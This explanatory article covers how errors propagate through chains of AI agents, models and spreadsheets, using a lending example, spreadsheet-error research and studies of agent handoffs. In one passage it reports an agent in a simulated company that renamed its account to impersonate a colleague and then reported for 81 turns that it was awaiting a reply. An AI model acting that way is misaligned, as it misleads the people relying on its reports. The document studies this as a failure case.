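# How errors in one automated model propagate through chains of dependent AI agents

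## What a chain of models or agents is, and how an error propagates through it

Organisations often connect automated systems into a chain, or pipeline, in which some systems use the outputs of others as inputs. For example, a bank's estimate of its future losses may rest on a forecast of house prices, which rests on a forecast of interest rates. Since 2025 or so, organisations have begun to add AI agents to these chains. Such agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can read documents, write code and send instructions to other software. Error propagation is the effect of a wrong value or claim in one component on the outputs of the components that depend on it. An early mistake may disappear along the way, pass through unchanged or grow, and the person who acts on the final output may never see the step where it entered.

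### Models, agents and the links between them

A model, in the broad sense, is a method that turns input data into an estimate, such as a credit score or a risk figure. In 2011, US regulators issued a letter, known as SR 11-7, on how banks should manage model risk, which is the possibility of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced that letter in April 2026 and excludes generative and agentic AI. The full text of SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, narrows the broad sense of "model" to complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, which rules out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and rule-based software with no such theory behind it.

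An agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools or act on other systems. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), identifies a loop as the feature that makes such a system an agent. The language model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to plan again. In a workflow, programmers fix the sequence of calls to the language model in advance. Errors can cascade through workflows too, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), so agents and workflows differ mainly in how well anyone can predict an error's path.

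A component that produces an output is upstream of the components that use it, and they are downstream of it. A handoff is the point where one component's output becomes another's input. Some handoffs use free text, and others use records with named fields. In an example from the 2026 report, a chatbot passes an employee's travel request to a booking agent in a sentence that omits the departure airport, and the booking agent guesses the city of the head office. With a form instead of a sentence, the empty airport field stops the booking until someone fills it in. Named fields make missing values visible, but they are much less effective against values that are well formed but wrong.

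A dependency graph shows the whole chain, with a node for each component and an arrow from each component to every other that uses its output. It is usually a directed acyclic graph, meaning that no path along the arrows leads back to its starting point. Two agents that send drafts back and forth would form a loop if each had only one node. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by giving every call to an agent its own node, so that three rounds of discussion become a sequence of separate steps.

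In mid-2026, the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted, including insurers, financial firms and online marketplaces, rarely connected agents to one another by design. Coding tools were the main exception. However, the companies already used agents to turn submitted documents into structured information, and some had arranged agents in stages with a single handoff between them. In lending, *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026) reported that the bank's first AI agent gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications.

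### One misread figure in a lending chain

Suppose a bank handles loan applications with five components. A document agent reads the applicant's papers and records an annual income. An income agent converts that to a monthly figure. A credit model, which is an ordinary statistical formula, compares the applicant's existing debt payments with the monthly income and estimates the chance of default. A terms agent refuses anyone whose chance of default is above 10% and offers everyone else a loan of up to 36 times monthly income. Finally, a limits agent looks at the loans granted and updates how much the bank may lend to borrowers of the same kind. Only the credit model is a model as SR 26-2 defines the term.

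The dependency graph is a straight line with one extra arrow from the income agent to the terms agent, because the terms agent uses the monthly income as well as the default estimate.

The applicant earned $10,500 last year and pays $350 a month on existing debts. The form prints the income as "10,500.0", but the document agent drops the decimal point and records $105,000. If no component detects the error, the figures are as follows.

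| Component | Output | With the true income | With the misread income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document agent | Annual income | $10,500 | $105,000 |
| Income agent | Monthly income | $875 | $8,750 |
| Credit model | Debt payments as a share of income | 40% | 4% |
| Credit model | Chance of default | 15% | 2% |
| Terms agent | Decision | Refusal | Loan of up to $315,000 |
| Limits agent | Limit for similar borrowers | Unchanged | Higher |

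The error does not have to propagate this way. The income agent might reject the record and ask for another document, correct the record if a pay slip in the same file shows $875 a month, or copy $105,000 into a summary for the next component. It might also transform the figure, as in the table, by dividing it by twelve. The result is still ten times too large, but an auditor who searches the later records for "105,000" will not find it.

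The credit model can respond to the error in fewer ways. It is a fixed formula, so it can reject an input only if its builders added a check, and a range check would not help here because $8,750 a month is an ordinary income. The formula turns an amount of money into a probability, and the error in that probability can't be described as "ten times too large". The terms agent then enlarges the error in the sense that matters to the bank, by letting someone who should have received nothing borrow $315,000. It also acts on the error by sending an offer that the applicant can sign. The limits agent acts on the error too, and this affects later applicants who have no connection with the misread form, because their limit is based partly on the misread income.

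This kind of growth is called amplification. The same chain can also shrink an error, which is called attenuation. If the document agent had recorded $10,600, the default estimate would have moved very slightly and stayed above 10%, so the refusal would have stood. For simple chains, one can calculate both effects in advance.

An agent's response to a bad input, unlike the credit model's, is hard to state as a rule. According to Yu and colleagues, an agent can reject, revise or adopt misleading information, and quite different mixtures of adoption and correction can lead to the same final answer. A correct loan decision is therefore weak evidence that every component worked. Reid and colleagues are more pessimistic in their 2025 report, writing that an agent typically accepts a flawed input as a valid premise, where a human colleague might have questioned it, and that each later agent builds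 on the flaw. They describe this pattern in general terms and don't measure how often it occurs. They also acknowledge that several agents can cancel out individual mistakes by voting or averaging their answers.

The misread income is a single-point error because at first it reaches only the income agent. If the credit model and the terms agent each looked up the income in the same wrong file, the error would be a shared-source error. Yu and colleagues make much the same distinction between "localized exposure" and "common exposure."

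### Fault, error and failure

Engineers who study dependable computing distinguish between faults, errors and failures, all of which everyday speech calls "errors". *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. In the lending chain, the fault is the entry of $105,000, the errors are the values that other components compute from it, and the failure is a loan to someone who cannot repay it.

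Which label applies depends on where one draws the boundary. Avižienis and colleagues describe an error inside component A as spreading until it reaches the service A delivers to component B, at which point A has failed. That failure is an external fault for B and introduces an error into B's own state. The entry of $105,000 is thus a failure of the document agent and an external fault for the income agent. An investigator could also trace the cause back a step, to the document agent's tendency to drop decimal points, which lay dormant until a form with a decimal point arrived. The word "adjudged" fits because someone has to decide how far back to trace the cause.

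Many errors never lead to a failure. The service may never use the wrong value, or a new value may overwrite it first. If the applicant withdraws before the terms agent runs, the $105,000 stays in a closed file and does no harm. A bank that counts only its bad loans will therefore undercount its misread forms.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to language-model agents. In one of its examples, a recorded run in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was renaming the account when the agent could have searched the staff directory. The error was the agent's assumption that Alex had received the question,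 and the failure was that the run ended with nothing done.

The gap between fault and symptom in that run seems fairly typical of failed runs. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems and found that the fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and that the median gap between fault and visible symptom was 67% of the run. A language model annotated the runs. The sample includes only failures, so these figures don't measure how often agents fail.

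### How far the comparison with spreadsheets holds

Most people have worked with a chain of dependent calculations in a spreadsheet. Excel formulas can use the results of other formulas, and the program stores the order in which to calculate them in a "calculation chain", according to Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata*. *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying structure as a directed acyclic graph, the same kind of graph that fits the lending chain. A formula's precedents are the cells it uses, directly or through other cells, and its dependents are the cells that use its result.

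The start of the lending chain fits in three spreadsheet cells. A1 holds the annual income, B1 divides A1 by twelve, and C1 divides the $350 of debt payments by B1. If someone types 105,000 into A1, the other two cells change at once, and every formula is still correct. Real spreadsheets can be far larger. In two collections of working files, one from the energy company Enron and one from the code-sharing site GitHub, Tang and colleagues found single cells with as many as 300,000 dependents and paths up to 200,000 steps long. These are extreme cases, but nobody checks a path that long by eye. Spreadsheets are therefore a fair comparison on the most important point, that a chain can produce a wrong result even though every step after the first did exactly what its designer intended.

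Unlike a formula, an agent can give different outputs for the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness in a model's output, to zero. Some variation remains even then, for instance because server load changes the order of tiny rounding steps. The researchers scored consistency on each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and averaged over tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tests cover only two benchmarks, but Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and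 colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, report the same pattern in agents that operate desktop software, which may succeed at a task once and fail when they repeat it.

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish solid faults, which an investigator can reproduce at will, from elusive ones, which depend on conditions that are hard to reproduce. A wrong spreadsheet cell is a solid fault, but a misread income may well be elusive. When the bank gives the same form to the same document agent the next day, the record shows a different figure, $10,500.

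Agents also reinterpret what they receive. A formula uses the number in a cell regardless of how it is described, but Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still succeed or fail depending on how an instruction is worded, even when its meaning stays the same. In a chain, the wording comes from the component upstream. Reinterpretation can also help catch errors, since an agent, unlike a formula, may notice that an income of $105,000 does not match the pay slip beside it.

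The remaining difference is that agents take actions, such as charging or refunding customers. In the simulated customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, though the newest models broke the rules much less often overall. When someone corrects cell A1 in a spreadsheet, every dependent cell recalculates, but correcting the income record at the bank leaves the signed offer of $315,000 valid and the lending limit too high. Running the terms agent again may even make things worse. As Wang and colleagues explain, software normally prevents duplicate payments by recognising a repeated request, but an agent writes its request afresh each time, and the second version may differ enough from the first to be processed as a new request.

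## How wrong values enter spreadsheets and go unnoticed

Researchers have studied errors in spreadsheets since the 1980s. They have asked volunteers to build spreadsheets and counted the mistakes, audited spreadsheets that companies were using, and planted errors to see who would find them. This work gives a rough idea of how often wrong values enter a chain of calculations, and a clearer idea of how easily people overlook them.

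### How often people make errors

Much of the evidence comes from syntheses by Raymond Panko of the University of Hawai'i. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) pooled 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built spreadsheets. On average, 3.9% of their cells contained an error. Programmers make mistakes at a similar rate, between 1.9% and 3.7% of lines of code in four large sets of industrial inspections. The cell error rate counts only cells where errors originate. Under the counting rule in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), a wrong formula counts once, even if it makes every dependent cell wrong.

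Even a low error rate per cell makes at least one error likely when a figure depends on many cells. If 100 cells feed a final figure, each has a 3.9% chance of error, and the errors are independent, then the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.961<sup>100</sup>, or 98%. With 25 cells, it is 63%. The final figure will be wrong somewhat less often than this, because some errors don't affect it.

Panko and Halverson sorted errors into three kinds. Mechanical errors are slips such as typing a wrong number or pointing to the wrong cell. Logic errors are wrong formulas, which come from a mistake in the mathematics or a misunderstanding of the subject. Omission errors leave out something the calculation needs. The mix of errors depends on the task. In one experiment, 45% were logic errors, 23% were mechanical and 31% were omissions. In another, omissions made up 53% and mechanical errors only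 3%. That task involved crews of two who worked three eight-hour days to build a wall, and many participants forgot to multiply by the number of workers, days or hours. Panko considers omissions especially dangerous because reviewers rarely notice them.

Working together reduces spreadsheet errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) summarises an experiment in which students working alone made errors in 5.6% of cells, pairs in 3.8% and groups of four in 1.9%. Yet 64% of the spreadsheets from groups of four contained at least one error, compared with 79% of those from individuals. Business students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet experience did not have significantly lower error rates than undergraduates.

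Laboratory spreadsheets are small, and nobody depends on them. For spreadsheets in actual use, Panko tallied 85 intensive inspections, most of them by commercial auditing firms. The inspections found errors in 94% of the files. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors*, disputed an earlier version of this tally, which also gave an average cell error rate of 5.2%. Three of the earlier version's seven sources were unpublished, and most gave little or no information on what they counted as an error. The largest source, a set of 30 financial models, recorded "issues" that auditors raised about first drafts, not confirmed errors. The developers then revised those drafts six times on average.

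Panko's 2016 tally also includes those 30 models. Without them, 50 of the remaining 55 spreadsheets (91%) still had errors, so the objection hardly affects that figure. It affects the cell error rate much more, because the only rates left come from three spreadsheets and are between 1.2% and 2.5%.

The critics also audited 50 working spreadsheets and found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how an error was defined. For *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007) then examined 25 spreadsheets from five organisations. Two researchers audited each file separately, pooled their findings and discussed every suspicious item with the person who had built the file. Of 381 issues, 117 turned out to be errors, which suggests that counting auditors' issues can greatly overstate the number of errors. Nine of the spreadsheets had no errors.

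Forty-seven of the 117 errors had no effect on any result. Often a formula pointed to the wrong cell, but that cell happened to contain the same value as the right one. Most of the others were small. Of the 66 errors whose effect the researchers could express as a percentage, 47 changed the result by less than 10% and four changed it by more than 100%. The largest dollar error was over $100 million.

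These audits may have missed errors. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) notes that the auditors of the first 50 spreadsheets averaged only 3.25 hours on each and worked without the developers' help. In the second study, volunteers chose which spreadsheet to submit, following instructions to pick one they understood well. The field evidence suggests that most working spreadsheets contain an error, at least about 1% of formulas are wrong, and a large share of these errors do little or no harm.

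### How often inspectors find them

People are much worse at finding errors than at avoiding them. Panko reports that across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, inspectors found an average of 60% of the errors in a spreadsheet. Some errors are much harder to find than others. In a study by Anderson, experienced developers searched for 14 planted errors. Seven of the errors were each found by fewer than 40% of the developers, and three of those by fewer than 10%. Nobody found all 14, and auditing software caught only 27% of them. In a separate experiment, described in a review by Powell and colleagues, inspectors who could see the formulas found no more errors than those who saw only the resulting numbers.

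In an experiment by Panko, individuals found 63% of the spreadsheet errors and teams of three found 83%. This improvement is smaller than independent checks would give. If three inspectors each missed 37% of errors independently, only 0.37<sup>3</sup>, or 5%, of errors would escape all three, but the actual teams missed 17%. The most likely explanation is that some errors are hard for everyone to find, so reviewers tend to miss the same ones. In another experiment, individuals found about a third of the errors and groups about two-thirds, so the benefit of a group seems more consistent than any particular detection rate.

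Powell and colleagues caution that most participants in these experiments had no training in finding errors. Trained auditors might do better, although they also face far larger files. Ordinary use of a spreadsheet does not reliably expose its errors either. When Teo and Tan asked 70 people to change some of the assumptions in spreadsheets they had built earlier, only 13 corrected any errors, and the changes introduced many new ones.

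### Five countries missing from an average

"Growth in a Time of Debt", a 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009 had average growth of roughly 3% to 4% a year when public debt was below 90% of national output (GDP), and −0.1% when debt was higher. In "Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?", Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) recalculated these averages from Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet and got 2.2% for the high-debt group.

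Part of the difference came from formulas that mistakenly averaged only rows 30 to 44. The countries continued to row 49, so the averages left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Only Belgium's absence affected the headline figure, because Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90% of GDP in the period, and the spreadsheet already excluded the years when Australia and Canada did.

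That left seven countries in the high-debt group, and Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country's average equal weight. The seven averages add up to −0.5, and dividing by seven gives the published −0.1%. With Belgium's 2.6% included, the average of the eight countries is 0.3%.

The rest of the difference came from choices about which data to use and how to weight them. The spreadsheet omitted several years just after the Second World War for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. This left New Zealand with a single high-debt year, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. Because every country counted equally, that one year had as much influence on the result as 19 years of British growth averaging 2.4%. Herndon and colleagues instead gave equal weight to each year in each country, and calculated the effect of every combination.

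| Average growth with debt above 90% of GDP | All countries in the formula | Five countries missing |
|---|---|---|
| All years included, each year counts equally | 2.2% | 1.9% |
| Some postwar years omitted, each year counts equally | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| All years included, each country counts equally | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Some postwar years omitted, each country counts equally | 0.3% | 0.0% |

The slip therefore lowered the average by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on the other choices. The last 0.1 point came from an error in copying New Zealand's figure from one sheet to another, which changed −7.6% to −7.9%.

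In their *Errata* (2013), Reinhart and Rogoff accepted that the formula was wrong and confirmed that it had lowered the average by about 0.3 points, but they defended their overall conclusion. Correcting the formula alone would hardly have changed the paper's message, because their figures still showed growth dropping from 2.5% in the group with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP to 0.3% in the group above it.

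The data choices had a larger effect. When the two economists added two of the missing years for New Zealand, the high-debt average rose to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which historical record of New Zealand's output they used. The weighting is more debatable. Herndon and colleagues call equal weight for each country arbitrary, but they concede that a country's growth in one year is related to its growth in the next, so 19 British years may not deserve 19 times the weight of one New Zealand year. Reinhart and Rogoff replied, in *Reinhart and Rogoff respond to criticism*, that their critics also found slower growth at high debt, 2.2% compared with 3.2% in the next-lower debt group. Both sides thus found somewhat slower growth above 90%, but the recalculation no longer showed a sudden collapse.

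By then George Osborne, the British finance minister, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, had often cited the paper. A budget plan that the US House of Representatives passed in 2013 used it as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth. These politicians might well have favoured spending cuts anyway, so nobody can say how much the paper changed policy, let alone how much the missing rows did.

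The error took almost three years to discover. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical data online, but without the exact series, years and methods behind the averages. Thomas Herndon, then a graduate student, repeatedly failed to reproduce the results. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), his co-author Robert Pollin at first assumed that Herndon was wrong and pressed him for about a month. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon's team their working spreadsheet, and its formulas contained the short range. Retraction Watch reported in *Influential Reinhart-Rogoff economics paper suffers spreadsheet error* (2013) that a note in the first version of the critique left Belgium out of its list of countries missing from the formula.

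### Test results beyond the last row

A file format's size limit also cut off rows of data in England in autumn 2020, causing the loss of thousands of COVID-19 test results.

Commercial laboratories sent their results as plain text files to Public Health England, then the national public health agency. An automatic process gathered them into Excel templates and loaded those into a central system, which supplied official dashboards and NHS Test and Trace, the service that traced infected people's contacts and told them to isolate. The templates used XLS, an old Excel format limited to 65,536 rows. BBC News' *Excel* (2020) reported that each test result took up several rows, so one template could hold only about 1,400 cases. The Conversation's *Why you should never use Excel to count coronavirus cases* explained that the process left out any cases beyond that.

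In this way 15,841 cases from 25 September to 2 October failed to reach the central system. The laboratories' files were correct, and so was every row that arrived. The error arose entirely at a handoff, and both the shortened files and the official totals looked normal. *Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) shows that reported new cases averaged 4,853 a day in the seven days before the discovery and never went above 5,599. When the agency added the missing cases, the daily total jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October.

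The missing rows mattered more to some users of the data than to others. The people tested received their own results as normal. Officials following the epidemic could tolerate a late correction. The government told a committee of the UK Parliament in a letter that the Chief Medical Officer's assessment of the disease had not changed substantially. But contact tracers needed each person's name within days, and they did not reach about 48,000 recent contacts of infected people in time.

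Because the missing cases were spread unevenly, and apparently by chance, across England's 315 local districts, Fetzer and Graeber could estimate the consequences by comparing districts. Infections later rose faster where more cases had gone missing. Across several versions of the analysis, the delay was associated with between 126,836 and 185,188 additional infections and between 1,521 and 2,049 additional deaths. The higher figures are about a third of all infections and two-fifths of all COVID-19 deaths in the period they studied.

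The two economists warn against taking these numbers at face value, because infections cross district borders and do not grow linearly. Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, an independent appraisal, praised the design but noted that unmeasured differences between districts might have affected the results. There is strong evidence that the lost rows caused serious harm, but the death toll is much less certain.

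Public Health England found the problem overnight on 2 October and began splitting large files as a quick fix. Its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) did not explain how it had found the problem. Sheila Bird, a statistician formerly at Cambridge, raised that question in comments to the Science Media Centre and pointed out that over 75% of the missing cases were from the most recent days. The loss was therefore growing when someone noticed it. Comparing the number of cases the laboratories sent with the number that arrived would probably have exposed it on the first day.

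### A misplaced bid and a wrong date

In the two remaining cases, a spreadsheet error led directly to a purchase. In 2003 TransAlta, a Canadian power company, bid at auction for contracts that protect their holders against the cost of sending electricity over crowded transmission lines. The company said a cut-and-paste mistake in a spreadsheet had matched bids with the wrong contracts. Each price was reasonable for the contract it was meant for, and the company's final check before it submitted the bids missed the mistake. TransAlta won more contracts than it wanted, at higher prices than it had meant to pay, and lost money on them.

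Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil revenue and is worth about $1.5 trillion. The finance ministry sets a benchmark index, a model portfolio that the fund's managers follow closely. According to the Norwegian Government, the index accounts for more than 99% of the historical fluctuations in the fund's return. A mistake in calculating the index therefore changes what the fund buys.

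In 2023 the fund disclosed such a mistake. Ingram's *He entered the wrong date and lost $92 million* quotes the *Financial Times* as reporting that the fund held slightly too many US bonds relative to bonds from the rest of the world, and lost 980 million kroner, or about $92 million. Ingram's title attributes the loss to a wrong date, but La Página's *El banco de Noruega perdió 86 millones de euros por un error* attributes it to a misplaced cell in a spreadsheet. La Página adds that the managers found the error in February and reversed it. The loss was only about 0.006% of the fund's value, which helps explain how the error could go unnoticed.

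### Why nobody noticed, and how typical these cases are

All the wrong values looked plausible. An average growth rate of −0.1% fitted the reasonable belief that heavy debt slows growth, and about 5,000 new infections a day fitted the previous week's figures. A check for impossible values would have missed all four errors. To catch them, someone needed to compare them with a second figure, such as the laboratories' own count of positive tests or an independent calculation of the index. The people and systems downstream had no such figure or did not look for one, so politicians quoted the growth rate and contact tracers called the people on their list.

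The size of each error was a poor guide to the harm it caused. Reinhart and Rogoff's formula left out five of its 20 countries, which changed the main result by a fraction of a percentage point. Public Health England's process lost 15% to 20% of new cases, so thousands of people did not know they should stay at home. The Norwegian error was tiny in relative terms but expensive because so much money followed the index. Timing also matters, because economists can correct an average years later, but calling an infected person's contacts late cannot undo the infections those contacts have already caused.

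Well-known spreadsheet errors are not a fair sample of all spreadsheet errors. An error becomes well known only if it does visible damage, someone traces the damage back to it, and the organisation's account becomes public, as happened with JPMorgan's faulty spreadsheet for estimating trading risk in 2012. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, which campaigns for better practice, keeps a public list of dozens of such cases, but Powell and colleagues describe the evidence on the impact of errors as largely anecdotal. The list can show how errors reach decisions, but not how often they do. The best available estimate of frequency is a rough one from professional auditors, who told Panko in 2003 that about 5% of spreadsheets had serious errors.

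The same selection probably distorts which causes appear most common. About 80% of the stories on the public list seem to involve a wrong formula, which an investigator can find by reading the spreadsheet. A wrong input is harder to find. In their audits, Powell and colleagues found that most spreadsheets did not record where their data came from, so there was no practical way to check it. Yet when Caulkins and colleagues interviewed 45 managers about the spreadsheet errors they had seen, the managers mentioned inaccurate data most often.

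## What happens to an error when one agent hands its work to the next

Like most of the audited spreadsheets, messages between AI agents often omit where a figure came from. They can also lose other information, because an agent usually rewrites what it receives. A wrong income stays unchanged in a spreadsheet cell, but an agent may turn it into a ratio, a sentence or a recommendation, and each version gives the next agent less to check.

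### What the message leaves out

Suppose the document agent in the lending chain had a form with a faint decimal point and a pay slip from the same file. It judged both $10,500 and $105,000 plausible, and recorded $105,000 as slightly more likely. Its message to the income agent contains only "annual income: $105,000". The message omits the figure's provenance (where it came from), the rejected alternative, and how close the decision was. A bank clerk with the same doubts might have pencilled a question mark in the margin. The income agent receives no such warning, so it divides the figure by twelve and carries on.

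Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, call this an "uncertain decision handoff" and describe it mathematically. The sender has a probability for each message it might send, but it transmits only the most probable message, without the probabilities. In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It sends the first query whether the probabilities are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 or 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so the receiver can't tell a confident choice from a near-tie. Entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, is 0.33 bits in the confident case and 1.58 bits in the near-tie, which is almost the maximum for three options.

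Any check based on the message alone must therefore give the same result in both cases. The receiver might notice that a query is vague or a figure looks odd, but it cannot tell how close the sender came to choosing something else. A tidy message looks as if someone has validated it, and Shi and colleagues call the resulting overconfidence "confidence laundering". Named fields may make this worse, since a correctly filled field looks verified.

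Ambiguity can disappear in the same way. One of the paper's examples is a question about where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The soundtrack has two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If an agent reports that Zimmer composed it and comes from Germany, the next agent has no reason to ask which composer the user meant.

Shi and colleagues also tested how much of the sender's uncertainty a receiver could recover. A small language model answered each question 20 times using web search, and they counted a question as uncertain if its answers varied widely. A separate predictor then classified questions as uncertain or stable, using only information that a handoff might contain. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random uncertain question above a random stable one, so guessing scores 0.5. The final answer alone gave 0.62, and adding a numerical confidence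 rating raised this to 0.67. A written description of the uncertainty gave 0.79, and the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it uses to produce text, gave 0.87.

The written description achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement, and any developer can ask for one. Passing on hidden states requires access to a model's internals and a receiver that can use them. The researchers deliberately chose a model that is often uncertain, so the scores may not carry over to stronger models. In a separate comparison of several receiving models, all were less overconfident when the handoff included a signal of uncertainty.

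*Lost in Communication*, a 2026 paper by Emde and colleagues, suggests that developers cannot avoid the problem by measuring the receiving agent's confidence instead. In the experiment, an orchestrator (an agent that delegates work to others) relayed a subagent's reply. The researchers applied four standard measures of uncertainty to both agents, with three open-weight models and tasks that included factual recall, estimating magnitudes and using tools. The two agents' uncertainty correlated only weakly, even when the researchers fixed the content of the relayed reply. This makes sense because the standard measures capture a model's uncertainty about its own output, and an orchestrator can have very little uncertainty about what to repeat, whether or not the statement is true.

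A confidence value helps only if it stays attached to the right claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a handoff can preserve the value but lose track of what it refers to. If the document agent is 90% sure that it read the digits correctly, and the income agent writes "$8,750 a month, 90% confidence", the terms agent may take the 90% as confidence that the applicant really earns that much.

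A claim can also lose the wording around it as agents pass it on. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, gave a language model a 195-word news article about a library renovation, asked it to share the important parts with the next agent, and repeated this for 100 steps. Across 100 chains, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 details survived. The city's name was always among them. Quotes, percentages and hedges fared worst, and about half of them were gone within one to three steps. In the article, a councillor who had voted against the plan argued that the budget was "likely to increase". If "likely" is dropped, an opponent's forecast can reach the reader as fact.

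Relaying can also make claims sound less certain. In a second study, Ghafouri and Ferrara started with ten texts on artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. All ten drifted towards moderate confidence, and the gap between the extremes shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60 on a ten-point scale, so a receiver could no longer tell a guess from a firm finding by its tone. People who read relayed texts found them more credible than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts. A chain of 100 steps is far longer than most organisations would build, and the instruction to share the important parts encouraged cuts. But hedges had a half-life of one step, so even a chain of four agents would probably lose most of them.

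Fuller messages can help. In a maze task, *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* found that agents did better when they exchanged probabilities for the possible moves instead of only their preferred move. The receiver must also be able to use the message, and in the artificial tasks of *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026), language models sometimes struggled even with complete messages. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents. Some agents withheld information, and others didn't ask for clarification when they needed it.

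### From a raw figure to an approved conclusion

The losses described so far can occur even when the receiving agent repeats a claim nearly unchanged. In most chains, the receiver also uses the claim in its own work. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) illustrates this with four agents that write a financial report. The error is a hallucination, a fluent but false or unsupported output from a language model.

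The researcher agent reports that a company's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion, but the company's filing gives $63.1 billion. At this point, anyone with the filing can find the mistake by looking up one line.

The analyst agent calculates that costs rose by 8.3% from the previous year. No line in the filing contains that percentage, so a checker has to work out which two figures went into it and repeat the division. If the analyst's arithmetic was right, the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion and the correct result would have been a fall of about 4%, so a 13% error in one input turned a decrease into an increase.

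Next, the writer agent turns the percentage into a sentence and attributes the rise in costs to supply chain disruptions. A checker now has to examine an amount, a change and a cause, and the cause may not appear in the filing. If someone corrects only the amount, the report will still explain an increase that never happened.

The reviewer agent has no access to the filing, so it checks only whether the report is consistent with itself, and approves it as well structured and soundly reasoned. This verdict is correct in the narrow sense that the wrong figures agree with one another, but it contains no number to look up. Singh and Pawar call the four states of the error raw fact, derived, narrative and invisible.

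### What happened to 346 planted errors

To see how often this happens, Singh and Pawar built the chain with the language model GPT-4o mini and gave it 140 questions about company filings. Each agent received only the text from the agent before it. After the researcher agent finished, a program altered two or three numbers in its output, making 346 errors in total. It changed amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

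Two checkers then searched each agent's output for the errors. GPT-4o, a larger language model, looked for suspicious claims without access to any source documents. It flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, 60.4% in the analyst's, 53.2% in the writer's and 50.9% in the reviewer's. A simple program that compared numbers with the correct ones also detected fewer errors, falling from 91.9% to 67.1%. For 82 of the errors (23.7%), neither checker found anything in the final report. Detection fell mostly when the analyst turned figures into ratios and the writer turned ratios into prose, and the reviewer changed it little.

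Some of this decline may be harmless, because no checker can find a number that the writer has left out. In another run without any checks, 39% of the altered figures were no longer recognisable in the final report. A program that only matched numbers could still detect two-thirds of the errors in the final report, so the results don't support the paper's strongest claim, that the transformations destroy the information needed to verify the original figure.

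A better language model finds more errors, but only up to a point. Singh and Pawar compared five models on the researcher's output, where the errors were easiest to find, and detection rates ranged from 51.4% to 87.0%. All the models found wrong percentages fairly often, but wrong dollar amounts were usually harder to find because a cost that is 20% too high can look normal for a large company. The spreadsheet errors in the previous section were hard to detect for the same reason, and a model without the source documents cannot fully overcome this difficulty.

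The paper's "escape probabilities" come from the experiment's other part, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash played all four agents. A program that had the reference figures checked the output of the researcher, the analyst and the writer, and passed any corrections to the next agent. The escape probability is the share of errors that a check did not flag. It was 24.6% after the researcher, 48.3% after the analyst and 89.3% after the writer. Because a checker with the right answers reviewed each handoff, these figures do not measure how often an error passes from one agent to the next without such a check.

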